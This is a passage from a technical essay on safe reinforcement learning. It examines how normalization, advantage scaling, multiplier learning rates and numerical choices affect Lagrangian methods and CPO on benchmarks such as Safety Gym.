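Achiam, who co-wrote the benchmark, soon moved to different code. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) trained PPO on Safety Gym with observation normalization, hidden layers of 512 units, a recurrent layer that retains information from earlier observations, a clipping range of 0.1 and batches of 13,312 steps. The paper reported that adding a proportional term to the multiplier update set a new state of the art over the 2019 benchmark.

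Their comparison with the ordinary Lagrangian update is sound on this point, because both versions ran in the same program. A comparison with the 2019 scores would mix the effect of the new update rule with the effects of the normalization, the larger network and the other changes. The cost limits also differed, since their main evidence comes from the harder Goal task for Doggo with a limit of 50, twice the limit Ray and colleagues used.

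### PPO as the unit of measurement

Dividing by PPO's result puts tasks with very different returns on one scale, but it makes every constrained agent's score depend on how good the PPO code is. Suppose PPO gets a return of 20 on a task, TRPO-Lagrangian 8 and PPO-Lagrangian 6. The two constrained agents then have normalized returns of 0.40 and 0.30. If observation normalization raised PPO's return to 25 and changed nothing else, those scores would fall to 0.32 and 0.24, even though both constrained agents would behave the same.

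The division can also hide an improvement. If the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 6 to 7.5, its normalized return would be 7.5/25 = 0.30, the same as before. A researcher looking only at normalized returns would conclude that observation normalization doesn't help PPO-Lagrangian.

On a single task, a different PPO reference cannot change which method has the higher return. Averaged over several tasks, it can. In this example, methods X and Y earn the same raw returns throughout, and a better program raises PPO's return on task A from 20 to 30:

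| | Task A | Task B | Average when PPO earns 20 on A | Average when PPO earns 30 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 or 30 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X | 10 | 2 | 0.350 | 0.267 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 0.325 | 0.283 |

X ranks above Y when the weaker PPO is the reference, but the order reverses with the stronger PPO. Improving PPO on task A reduces that task's weight in the average, which lowers X's ranking because X earned most of its score on that task.

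The published scores allow a similar check, with TRPO as the reference in place of PPO. Dividing CPO's averages by TRPO's gives an approximate result, since each number already averages six tasks:

| CPO's return relative to | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |
| TRPO | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Among the robots, CPO appears weakest on Doggo when its results are compared with PPO's, but strongest there when they are compared with TRPO's. CPO builds on TRPO, so part of its apparent weakness on Doggo is TRPO's own weakness on that robot.

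Tasks on which PPO earns little influence the average most. In the learning curves of Ray and colleagues, the scales for Point's Goal and Button tasks go up to 25 or 30, but those for Point's Push tasks go up to only 10 and 5. If PPO earned 1 on a Push task and TRPO earned 3, that task alone would add 2/18, or 0.11, to TRPO's average, which is more than TRPO's entire lead of 0.094.

Normalized violations depend on PPO's cost in the same way. An agent with a cost of 35 exceeds the limit of 25 by 10. If unconstrained PPO has a cost of 125, which is 100 over the limit, the agent's normalized violation is 10/100 = 0.10. If a better PPO implementation collects more reward by driving through more hazards and has a cost of 225, the violation drops to 0.05. If a weak implementation produces an agent that barely moves and has a cost of 45, the violation rises to 0.50. However, changing PPO's cost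 cannot reduce a violation to zero, so CPO's failure to meet the limit does not depend on the quality of the PPO code.

Ray and colleagues also plotted the raw returns, costs and cost rates for every task. Researchers need these values to compare the agents with those from another codebase, because the same score of 0.3 can represent very different returns when the PPO references differ.

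## Advantage scaling and learning rates inside the Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method adds reward and cost together at every policy update, so their relative scale affects what the agent learns, not just its benchmark score. The multiplier λ alone sets the balance between the two in the formulas, but in an implementation, any code that rescales the advantages also affects it.

### Three ways to normalize two advantages

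Suppose a program multiplies the reward advantages by k_r and the cost advantages by k_c before it combines them. The policy then follows k_r A_r − λk_c A_c. Dividing this by k_r doesn't change the direction of the update and leaves A_r − pA_c, with

p = λ k_c / k_r

This p is the effective penalty, the number of raw units of reward that cancel one raw unit of cost.

Let σ_r and σ_c be the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages in a batch, and let Ã be an advantage minus its batch mean. Centering only subtracts the mean, while standardizing (full advantage normalization) also divides by the standard deviation. A program can standardize the reward advantages and only center the cost advantages, standardize both separately, or combine them first and standardize the result, dividing by the combination's standard deviation, σ_mix. The last column of the table assumes σ_r = 0.5,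 σ_c = 2 and λ = 1.

| Order | Combined advantage | Effective penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost centering | Ã_r/σ_r − λÃ_c | λσ_r | 0.5 |
| Separate standardization | Ã_r/σ_r − λÃ_c/σ_c | λσ_r/σ_c | 0.25 |
| Joint standardization | (Ã_r − λÃ_c)/σ_mix | λ | 1 |

Suppose λ is 1, and the reward and cost advantages are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. An action has a reward advantage 1 above the batch mean and a cost advantage 2 above it. Standardizing the reward advantage but only centering the cost advantage gives a combined advantage of 2 − 2 = 0. Standardizing each separately gives 2 − 1 = +1, and standardizing them jointly gives −1/2.06, or about −0.5. With the same data and the same λ, the action therefore becomes more likely under separate standardization and less likely under joint standardization, while cost centering pushes it neither way.

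The effective penalty can also change during training while λ stays constant. Under separate standardization, if σ_c falls from 2 to 0.2, p rises tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5. The penalty rises because the agent's costs have become more uniform, which usually happens when the agent has become safer.

A tenfold change is extreme. As a rough guide, suppose an action affects only the cost of its own step, and a fraction q of the agent's steps are unsafe. Then σ_c is √(q(1 − q)). If unsafe steps fall from 100 to 25 per 1,000, σ_c falls from 0.30 to 0.16 and the penalty roughly doubles. For the penalty to rise tenfold, unsafe steps would have to fall about a hundredfold.

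Standardizing cost advantages separately in each minibatch makes the penalty noisier when minibatches are small. If 2.5 percent of steps are unsafe, about 20 percent of minibatches of 64 random steps contain no unsafe step. The cost advantages in those minibatches consist of the delayed effects of actions and the errors of the cost value network, and dividing by their small standard deviation inflates both to the usual size.

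Cost centering avoids this but makes the penalty p proportional to σ_r, the standard deviation of the reward advantages. If σ_r rises from 0.5 to 2 once the agent starts reaching goals, the penalty quadruples. Only joint standardization keeps p equal to λ throughout training.

A formula for the combined advantage often doesn't show the order. The example code in the documentation of SafePO, a sister library of OmniSafe, computes (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ) from stored reward and cost advantages, the same expression that OmniSafe uses. In the example above, this line could produce an effective penalty of 0.5, 0.25 or 1, depending on how the program treated the advantages before storing them. A researcher comparing SafePO, OmniSafe, the Safety Starter Agents and FSRL, another library of constrained methods, therefore has to read the code that stores the advantages as well as the code that combines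 them.

### Whether λ cancels the rescaling

Rescaling the penalty by a constant affects the path to equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself, because λ adapts. If the code makes the effective penalty too small, cost stays above the limit and λ rises until the penalty is right.

Let κ = k_c/k_r, so that p = κλ. Multiplying both sides of the multiplier update by κ gives

p ← max(0, p + κη(J_c − d))

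Rescaling the advantages has the same effect as changing the multiplier's learning rate from η to κη and its starting value from λ₀ to κλ₀.

A simple model shows how much this can affect violations. Let p* be the penalty that holds cost at the limit, and suppose that cost changes by −a(p − p*) per update, where a measures how quickly the policy responds. If training starts with cost at the limit and no penalty, then, treating updates as continuous time t,

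J_c − d = p* √(a/(κη)) · sin(√(aκη) · t)

With p* = 1, a = 1 and η = 0.01, cost under joint standardization (κ = 1) peaks at 10 above the limit, and a full oscillation takes 63 updates. Under separate standardization with the example's deviations (κ = 0.25), cost peaks at 20 above the limit, and a full oscillation takes 126 updates. The penalty oscillates around the same correct value in both cases. Real training adds damping and noise, so the model is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

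To test the effect of scale, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards in Safety Gym tasks by 0.1, 1 and 10 while keeping the multiplier settings fixed. Rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the penalty it needs by the same factor. On the Point robot's Goal task with a cost limit of 25, the curves for cost, return and λ differed greatly across the three scales. With rewards ten times as large, λ had still not reached its final value when training ended, so it had not fully compensated for the rescaling.

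They then added a correction to the policy gradient:

(1 − u)∇J_r − uβ∇J_c,  u = λ/(1 + λ),  β = ‖∇J_r‖/‖∇J_c‖

The factor β rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so the two always have equal weight at λ = 1. With this correction, the learning curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. Results were similar in other tasks and settings. Stooke and colleagues suggest that running normalization of rewards and costs could have a similar effect, but they did not test it.

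The correction makes settings easier to transfer between tasks, but it also changes the effective penalty in raw units from λ to λβ. If the reward gradient has length 2 and the cost gradient has length 0.5, β is 4, so a λ of 1 applies a penalty of 4. This resembles separate standardization, with gradient lengths in place of standard deviations, and the penalty can drift in the same way.

The factor also determines the value of λ at equilibrium. The policy stops moving when the reward and cost terms cancel. Their lengths are (1 − u)‖∇J_r‖ and u‖∇J_r‖, so they can cancel only if u = 1/2, which means λ = 1, or if the reward gradient is zero. Stooke and colleagues describe the factor as encouraging an optimal λ of 1, but with exact gradients it makes λ = 1 necessary for equilibrium whenever the reward gradient is nonzero.

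### Experiments on the order of normalization

The most direct test of the order comes from language and driving models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds a Lagrangian multiplier to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, standardizes their total rewards within the group, and uses the results as advantages in PPO's clipped objective. The paper compares joint standardization ("scalarizing rewards") with separate standardization ("scalarizing advantages").

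The first task was a 10-by-10 grid in which 20 percent of the tiles were lava and the agent had to keep its battery charged. The limit for each kind of violation was 1 percent. With joint standardization, both violation rates fell almost to zero early and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards the limit, so the agent used the risk it was allowed, and results varied less across the five seeds.

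The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter driving model and language models of three sizes that solved school mathematics problems. The table adds the PPO-Lagrangian results for these models. The driving score combines safety rules with progress and comfort, and the mathematics score is the share of correct answers.

| | Joint standardization | Separate standardization | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
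| Driving, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.640 | 0.712 | 0.604 |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 0.731 | 0.887 | 0.891 |

Separate standardization beat joint standardization in every row. The difference was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, which was rewarded for short answers, with correctness as one of the constraints. With joint standardization, the model's answers averaged 120 tokens and were often wrong, while with separate standardization they averaged 257 tokens.

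The driving runs show that an adaptive multiplier doesn't always correct a bad scale in time. With joint standardization, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance on real scenes reached only 0.887 against a target of 0.99. With separate standardization, compliance reached 0.928, also below the target.

These results seem to contradict the table of effective penalties because the two use different units. The table uses raw units, in which joint standardization is the only order that preserves the trade-off the Lagrangian defines. Girgis and colleagues measure each signal's weight after dividing the signal by its own standard deviation, and by that measure joint standardization lets the signal with more variance dominate. In the example with standard deviations of 0.5 for reward and 2 for cost, it gives reward a weight of 0.24 and cost a weight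 of 0.97, although λ is 1. Separate standardization gives both a weight of 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, but they defend it because it makes learning more stable.

Their evidence supports separate standardization more strongly for GRPO than for PPO-Lagrangian. GRPO computes a separate σ_mix for every group, so joint standardization gives groups with varied outputs less weight in the total update. A PPO program that normalizes over the whole batch has a single σ_mix and doesn't have this problem. The driving and mathematics tables also lack confidence intervals.

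In GRPO, separate standardization has the side effect of penalizing a violation more strongly the rarer it is in its group. If only one output in a group of G violates a constraint, its standardized cost is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. A designer may want this scaling for a serious accident, but λ doesn't control it.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, used the joint order but normalized each time step separately across parallel drives. Their task was to manage a hybrid vehicle's power over 3,605 steps, with a constraint on the battery's charge at the last step only. They normalized by time step because the future return varies much more at the start of a drive, when thousands of rewards are still to come, than at the end. If the return's standard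 deviation over the whole batch is ten times that at the last step, normalizing with the batch value leaves the last step's advantages with a standard deviation of 0.1.

They also added a second penalty after the normalization, so its weight was never divided. Their method sustained feasibility 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. But it also dropped the value network, used a different neural network and ranked whole drives by feasibility, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of normalization alone.

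### Dividing by 1 + λ

Dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ scales reward and cost by the same factor, so it changes only the size of the gradient and leaves the effective penalty unchanged. Stooke and colleagues introduced this rescaling because a large λ can make policy updates too large, and they used it in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary Lagrangian update.

In TRPO-Lagrangian, the division has no effect. Let g be the gradient of the combined surrogate and H the matrix that approximates the KL divergence. TRPO proposes the step

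√(2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g

If g becomes five times as large, H⁻¹g also becomes five times as large, but the square root becomes one fifth as large, so the step is unchanged. For the same reason, the final division in joint standardization doesn't affect the step. The effective penalty still does, because it changes the direction of g, so the order of normalization matters as much in TRPO-Lagrangian as in PPO-Lagrangian.

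In PPO-Lagrangian, Adam cancels a constant gradient scale but not a sudden change in scale, because it divides a short-term average of the gradient by the square root of a long-term average of its square. With Adam's usual settings, these averages cover roughly the last 10 and 1,000 gradient steps, respectively.

If a steady gradient becomes five times as large, for instance because λ has risen from 0 to 5, Adam's steps are 3.7 times their normal size after 20 more gradient steps, 3.0 times after 80, and 1.2 times after 1,000. When the reward and cost gradients have equal length and are perpendicular, dividing by 1 + λ prevents most of this surge, because it keeps the combined gradient between 0.7 and 1 times the length of the reward gradient for every λ. If the cost gradient is much longer than the reward gradient, the combined gradient still grows as λ rises.

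Dividing by 1 + λ can also unintentionally strengthen an entropy bonus relative to reward. When λ is 9, the reward advantage has a tenth of its original weight, but the entropy bonus keeps its full weight. The incentive to act randomly therefore grows relative to reward just when cost is a problem. Standardizing after the combination cancels the division, since σ_mix shrinks by the same factor of 1 + λ.

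### The multiplier's learning rate and starting value

Since rescaling acts like a change of η and λ₀, the same values can have different effects in different programs. The SafePO example starts λ at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25, and then updates it with a measured cost of 50. The ordinary rule would raise λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876, so cost would have nearly as much weight as reward after a single update.

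A program could also pass the violation to Adam as a gradient. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate whatever the size of the violation, so λ would rise only to 0.036 and would take nearly 30 updates in the same direction to reach 1. The first update can therefore differ by a factor of 25 between two papers that both report a multiplier learning rate of 0.035.

OmniSafe's tutorial warns that Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. The agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may break the cost limit if they are too small.

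Stooke and colleagues measured this trade-off on the Doggo robot's harder Goal task. As they raised the multiplier's learning rate, violations decreased and the swings in cost became shorter and smaller until they disappeared, as the oscillation model predicts. But return also fell at high rates, because too few updates improved task performance. In a run on Doggo's Button task with a rate of 0.1, the penalty jumped between its extremes, so the policy alternated between learning only from reward and learning only from cost.

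The largest study of these settings is *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). For each of four tasks with the Point robot, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ and ten seeds, and compared the best fixed value with multipliers that change during training. The best value differed between tasks, and return fell once λ exceeded it. The ordinary multiplier update matched the best fixed λ on two tasks and did better on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to learning taking a very different course when λ changes. This is further evidence that the final policy depends on the history of λ and not only on its equilibrium value.

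A revised version of the study covers eight tasks, two cost limits per task and 2,480 training runs. Its conclusion is more cautious. The best method differed between tasks and even between two cost limits on the same task. On the Point robot's Goal task, no method met the cost limit of 25 on average. On the same robot's Circle task, a fixed λ chosen for a cost of 25 produced a cost of 4.75.

The two versions also use different code-level choices:

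| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Gradient-ratio factor β | not listed | yes |
| Hidden layers | 64 and 64, tanh | 512 and 512, ELU |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 1,024 |
| Passes over each batch | 40 | 20 |

The tasks and limits also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the different conclusion comes from the code. But the same learning rate of 0.035 has a different effect in the revised version, because β rescales the cost gradient.

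The factor also makes the revised results for fixed multipliers harder to interpret. With exact gradients, a policy under this rule can stop changing only if λ = 1 or the reward gradient is zero. For any λ below 1 the reward term would eventually dominate, and for any λ above 1 the cost term would. The measured curves are smoother than this implies, probably because the gradients are noisy and training is finite. Even so, fixing λ at 3 in these experiments does not fix the trade-off at 3 units of reward per unit of cost.

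### PID control and later multiplier updates

Control engineers call the ordinary update integral control, because it adds up past violations. The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues adds two faster signals:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here Δ = J_c − d is the current violation, I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. With K_P = 0.1, a cost 20 above the limit immediately adds 2 to λ, and that addition disappears when cost returns to the limit. The D term can raise λ while cost is rising but still below the limit. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary update with η = K_I.

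In the oscillation model, the proportional term, with coefficient K_P, adds damping, so the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues measured this with K_P at 0.25 and 1 on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting. The proportional term lowered the total violation during training for all multiplier learning rates below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. On Doggo's Button task, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

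Other studies have not found that PID control has a reliable advantage. Spoor and colleagues conclude that it needs careful tuning and doesn't consistently beat the ordinary update. Their settings partly explain this result. They used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0 for PID control, but a learning rate of 0.035 for the ordinary update. When cost is 20 above the limit, the ordinary rule as they print it adds 0.7 to λ per update. Their PID rule adds 0.002 per update through the integral term, plus 0.002 in total through the proportional term. The comparison is therefore largely between a fast multiplier and a slow one. Spoor and colleagues call their setting the most common in practice and list the lack of alternatives as a limitation.

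*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a safe RL method that adds information to the state, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. In a task with a car robot, PID-Lagrangian had an average cost of 13.7 during training and TRPO-Lagrangian 16.7, and their average task scores were the same. In the worst 1 percent of episodes, the cost was at least 83 with PID-Lagrangian and at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. An agent trained without a constraint had an average cost of 19.9, which left little room for either method to show an improvement.

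Several groups proposed new controllers in 2026. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unknown influences on a system and compensates for them. The largest reductions they report on OmniSafe benchmarks are 74 percent in the number of violations, 89 percent in their size and 67 percent in average cost.

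Their update has two parts. One replaces the fixed limit d with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to d. If cost starts at 65 and is steady, and the limit is 25, the target is still 54 after one time constant and reaches 27 after five. The other part is the controller itself. If the target stays fixed at d, their formula becomes a PID rule with

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂,  K_I = ωk₁,  K_D = k₂ + ω

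where k₁ and k₂ are feedback gains and ω is the speed of the disturbance estimate. Any improvement over a PID rule with these same gains must therefore come from the moving target. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for ω that should reduce tuning, but it depends on how strongly unknown disturbances react to cost, which a user would have to estimate.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine separate standardization with a modified multiplier update for robot control:

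λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d) + k_d(J_c − J_c,old))

The last term, described as momentum, acts as the proportional term of a PID rule as long as λ stays above zero. Summed over many updates, it equals k_d times the difference between current and initial cost.

Ding and colleagues also add a quadratic penalty on violations. Their theory applies it to the raw violation J_c − d, but their printed policy update applies it to the clipped cost surrogate, which uses normalized advantages. If the normalization centers the advantages, this surrogate is zero at the start of every update, even when the agent is far above the limit. The quadratic term then penalizes an increase in cost during the update rather than the violation itself. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quadratic penalty for a related purpose,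 to give immediate feedback while a separate multiplier for each state is still adjusting to the policy.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the multiplier's learning rate altogether. After each batch, their program searches for the λ that minimizes

τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where R and C are the total reward and cost of an episode, c is the average cost, and τ and β are constants. The first term gives more weight to episodes with high reward and low cost. Let m be the average cost with these weights at λ = 0. The solution is positive whenever c + m exceeds d. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 15 and an m of 15, the agent already faces a penalty although it meets the limit.

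This removes one setting but makes others more important. Yu and colleagues show that the method settles exactly at the cost limit only if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at that limit, and nobody knows the optimal multiplier in advance. The constant τ is in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes how much extra weight the formula gives to the best episodes. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on HASARD, a set of tasks with camera images, the PPO version earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the cost limit on average. The method can therefore work well with suitable constants, though these results don't show that its behaviour is independent of scale.

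### Annealing, value clipping and early actions

Three other code-level choices interact with the multiplier. The effects below follow from the update rules, and none of the experiments above isolated them.

Learning-rate annealing slows the policy but usually not λ. This works against the convergence theory, which requires the policy to adapt faster than the multiplier. In the oscillation model, annealing lowers a, the speed at which cost responds. If the policy's learning rate slowly falls to a tenth of its starting value, each full oscillation takes 3.2 times as long. Swings in cost shrink by about 44 percent, and swings in λ grow by about 78 percent.

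The longer swings can distort the final results. Spoor and colleagues report averages over the last 5 percent of training, which is about 88 of 1,750 updates in their revised version. With linear annealing to zero, the learning rate would be below 5 percent of its initial value during those updates. A swing that took 63 updates at the start of training would take more than 280, so the average would cover less than a third of it. The reported cost could then lie above or below the limit depending on where in the swing training ended. Annealing the multiplier's learning rate at the same pace would at least keep the relative speeds constant.

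Value clipping also affects the cost value network if a program applies it there. Programs that scale rewards often leave costs in raw units, and a clipping threshold of 0.2 can then be very tight. With γ at 0.99, an agent that acts unsafely in 20 percent of its steps has a cost value of about 20. If it learns to reduce that share to 2.5 percent, the correct value falls to 2.5. At 0.2 per update, the prediction would need about 88 updates to fall that far.

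An error in the cost value network that is the same in every state does little harm, because centering the cost advantages removes it. Uneven errors are harmful, for example when the network still predicts high cost around a hazard that the new policy passes safely. The multiplier continues to respond to the measured costs, so the agent may face a rising penalty on the wrong actions. Safety Gym's original PPO code avoided this problem because it had no value clipping.

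Initial action noise affects λ through the costs of the first few batches. Suppose a policy with a standard deviation of 1 has a cost of 60 per episode during its first ten updates, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a cost of 30. With a limit of 25 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, λ rises to about 12.3 for the noisier policy and 1.8 for the other. Dividing by 1 + λ then gives reward 8 percent of the total weight for the noisier policy and 36 percent for the other.

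If both agents then stop moving and their costs drop to zero, λ falls by 0.875 per update. λ takes 14 updates to return to zero for the noisier policy and 2 for the other. During those 14 updates, the noisier agent gets little encouragement to approach a goal, even though it no longer does anything unsafe.

A smaller initial standard deviation can also raise early costs. In a navigation task, strong random noise may make a robot jitter on the spot and never reach a hazard, while a less noisy policy drifts into one. A smaller initial standard deviation is therefore a more reliable default for learning the task than for controlling λ, and its effect on early costs depends on where the hazards are.

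## CPO and the units of its constraint

CPO exceeded its cost limit in Safety Gym, although Achiam and colleagues had reported in 2017 that it held cost at the limit better than a Lagrangian method did. Achiam also co-wrote the Safety Gym study.

Part of the cause may be how a program scales its cost advantages. A Lagrangian multiplier adapts to bad scaling over many updates, but CPO starts afresh at each update and cannot correct a scaling error this way.

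### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrower safe zone. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle.

| | Point-Circle | Ant-Circle | Humanoid-Circle | Point-Gather | Ant-Gather |
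|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps per episode | 50–65 | 500 | 1,000 | 15 | 500 |
| Cost limit | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GAE factor for cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure predictor | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The failure predictor is a small network that estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The program added this probability to the cost, so the agent had to keep a higher total under the limit. In Ant-Gather, the program added only a hundredth of the probability.

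The comparison method, primal-dual optimization, was essentially TRPO-Lagrangian, with the same trust region, line search and predictor as CPO. Its multiplier started at 0 and had a learning rate of 0.01, the better of two rates the team tried. The team ran 5 seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit on all five tasks. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it on the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run at around iteration 350, and then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could reduce its return substantially.

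When the program used the predictor, these curves include the predictor's addition to the cost. In a separate test of the original cost, the predictor almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO nearly met the limit even without it.

### The CPO step

Let x be the change in the policy's parameters. At each update, CPO solves

maximize gᵀx  subject to  c + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

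Here g is the gradient of the reward surrogate, b is the gradient of the cost surrogate, and c = J_c − d is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution depends on three numbers:

q = gᵀH⁻¹g,  r = gᵀH⁻¹b,  s = bᵀH⁻¹b

The number r is positive if a step towards more reward also raises cost. The largest change in cost that any step inside the trust region can cause, according to the approximation, is √(2δs). CPO compares this with the distance between the current cost and the limit:

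| Current cost | Distance to the limit | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | more than √(2δs) | ordinary TRPO step |
| Below the limit | less than √(2δs) | constrained solution |
| Above the limit | less than √(2δs) | constrained solution |
| Above the limit | more than √(2δs) | recovery step |

The constrained solution has the form x = tH⁻¹(g − νb), where t sets the size of the step and ν is the multiplier on cost. If the TRPO step already satisfies the cost condition, ν is 0. Otherwise,

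t = √((2δ − c²/s) / (q − r²/s)),  ν = (c/t + r)/s

Suppose there are two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.5, so a step has length at most 1. Let g = (3, 4), b = (5, 0) and c = −2, so cost is 2 below the limit. The TRPO step is (0.6, 0.8), which would raise cost by 3 and put it 1 over the limit. CPO gets t = 0.229 and ν = 0.25, and takes the step (0.40, 0.92) instead. This raises cost by exactly 2 and keeps 97 percent of the TRPO step's predicted gain in reward.

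The recovery step uses the whole trust region to reduce cost:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

In the example, this lowers cost by 5. A policy 7 over the limit would need one recovery step and then a constrained step.

### Numerical choices inside the step

For a real network, H is too large to invert. Ray and colleagues used hidden layers of 256 units. The connections between two such layers have 65,536 parameters, and H would need more than 4 billion entries for these alone. Programs therefore find H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with a vector and improves its answer at each iteration.

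The number of iterations is a code-level choice. FSRL's CPO code uses 10, while SafePO's default is 15. Stopping early leaves an error in both vectors, so the step may not satisfy the cost condition exactly.

Both libraries also add a damping value of 0.1 to the diagonal of H to keep the calculation stable. This shrinks H⁻¹g by 9 percent in a direction where H is 1, and by 99 percent in a direction where H is 0.001. Damping therefore suppresses changes to parameters that hardly affect the policy on average, even if they matter in a few dangerous states. It also lowers s, so the program chooses the constrained solution less often.

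Estimating H from only some of the recorded states can save time. OmniSafe (2023) has a setting that uses every nth state, and SafePO has the same setting with a default of 1, which uses them all. With a value of 10, a batch of 20,000 steps would supply 2,000 states for H. The estimate would be noisier, but the line search can still check the KL divergence on the full batch.

FSRL and OmniSafe both use a line search that shortens a step until it passes their checks. The KL divergence must stay within δ, and the cost surrogate must rise by no more than the remaining room below the limit, or not at all if cost is already over the limit. Both libraries require reward to improve only if cost started below the limit.

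OmniSafe and FSRL differ in what they do when a step keeps failing the safety tests. OmniSafe tries 20 lengths, each 0.8 times the last, and leaves the policy unchanged if none passes. FSRL first rescales the step to a length of 1, discarding the length that CPO calculated, and then tries 10 lengths. If all 10 fail, its source code does not restore the old parameters, so the policy keeps the last rejected step, which has a length of 0.13.

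### Why cost advantages need the right scale

As in TRPO, dividing all reward advantages by the same number leaves CPO's step unchanged. Dividing the cost advantages can change the step, because it rescales bᵀx but not c, and CPO's constraint adds the two together in units of cost per episode.

In the example, cost is 2 below the limit and the TRPO step would raise it by 3. If the program divides the cost advantages by 2, b becomes (2.5, 0) and the predicted rise is 1.5. The step passes the constraint check, and cost ends up 1 over the limit. The line search does not catch the error because it uses the same halved advantages.

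Let k be the predicted change in cost divided by the true change, so k is 0.5 here. Suppose the reward always pushes cost upward, so that CPO uses up all the room it thinks it has. It then chooses a step with a predicted change of −c, and the true change is −c/k. Let e be any further error in the prediction, for example because the new policy visits different states. After the update,

c_next = (1 − 1/k)c + e

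With k = 1 and no error, cost reaches the limit in one update. With k = 0.5, it alternates between 2 below and 2 above the limit. With k below 0.5, the swings grow until the trust region stops them. If k is greater than 0.5 and e is constant, cost settles ke above the limit. With k = 2 and e = 5, that is 10 above the limit, so overestimating the effect on cost can also be unsafe.

This may explain a remark in the appendix of the 2017 paper. Achiam and colleagues found that a GAE factor of 1 for cost made the program substantially overestimate the cost gradient on the ant and humanoid tasks, which led to unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 after trying 0.5, 0.92 and 1. When cost is over the limit, an overestimated gradient makes too small a correction look sufficient.

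Standardizing the cost advantages in effect sets k. If the scale is otherwise correct, dividing by their standard deviation σ_c gives k = 1/σ_c. As the agent becomes safer and σ_c falls, k rises and any constant prediction error has a larger effect. Subtracting the mean matters less, because adding a constant to every advantage does not change the expected gradient.

SafePO standardizes cost advantages by default, and OmniSafe has a setting with the same name. The name doesn't show whether the code divides by σ_c or only subtracts the mean. The difference matters for CPO because dividing by σ_c changes the units of its cost condition, and therefore what the condition means.

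### From one step to a whole episode

Even raw cost advantages need a conversion, because a program usually averages the surrogate over recorded steps, while the limit applies to a whole episode. If a new policy raises cost by 0.01 per step, the total cost of a 1,000-step episode rises by 10. The program must therefore either multiply the surrogate by 1,000 or divide c by 1,000. In the discounted version of the 2017 theory, the factor is 1/(1 − γ), or 200 for the paper's γ of 0.995.

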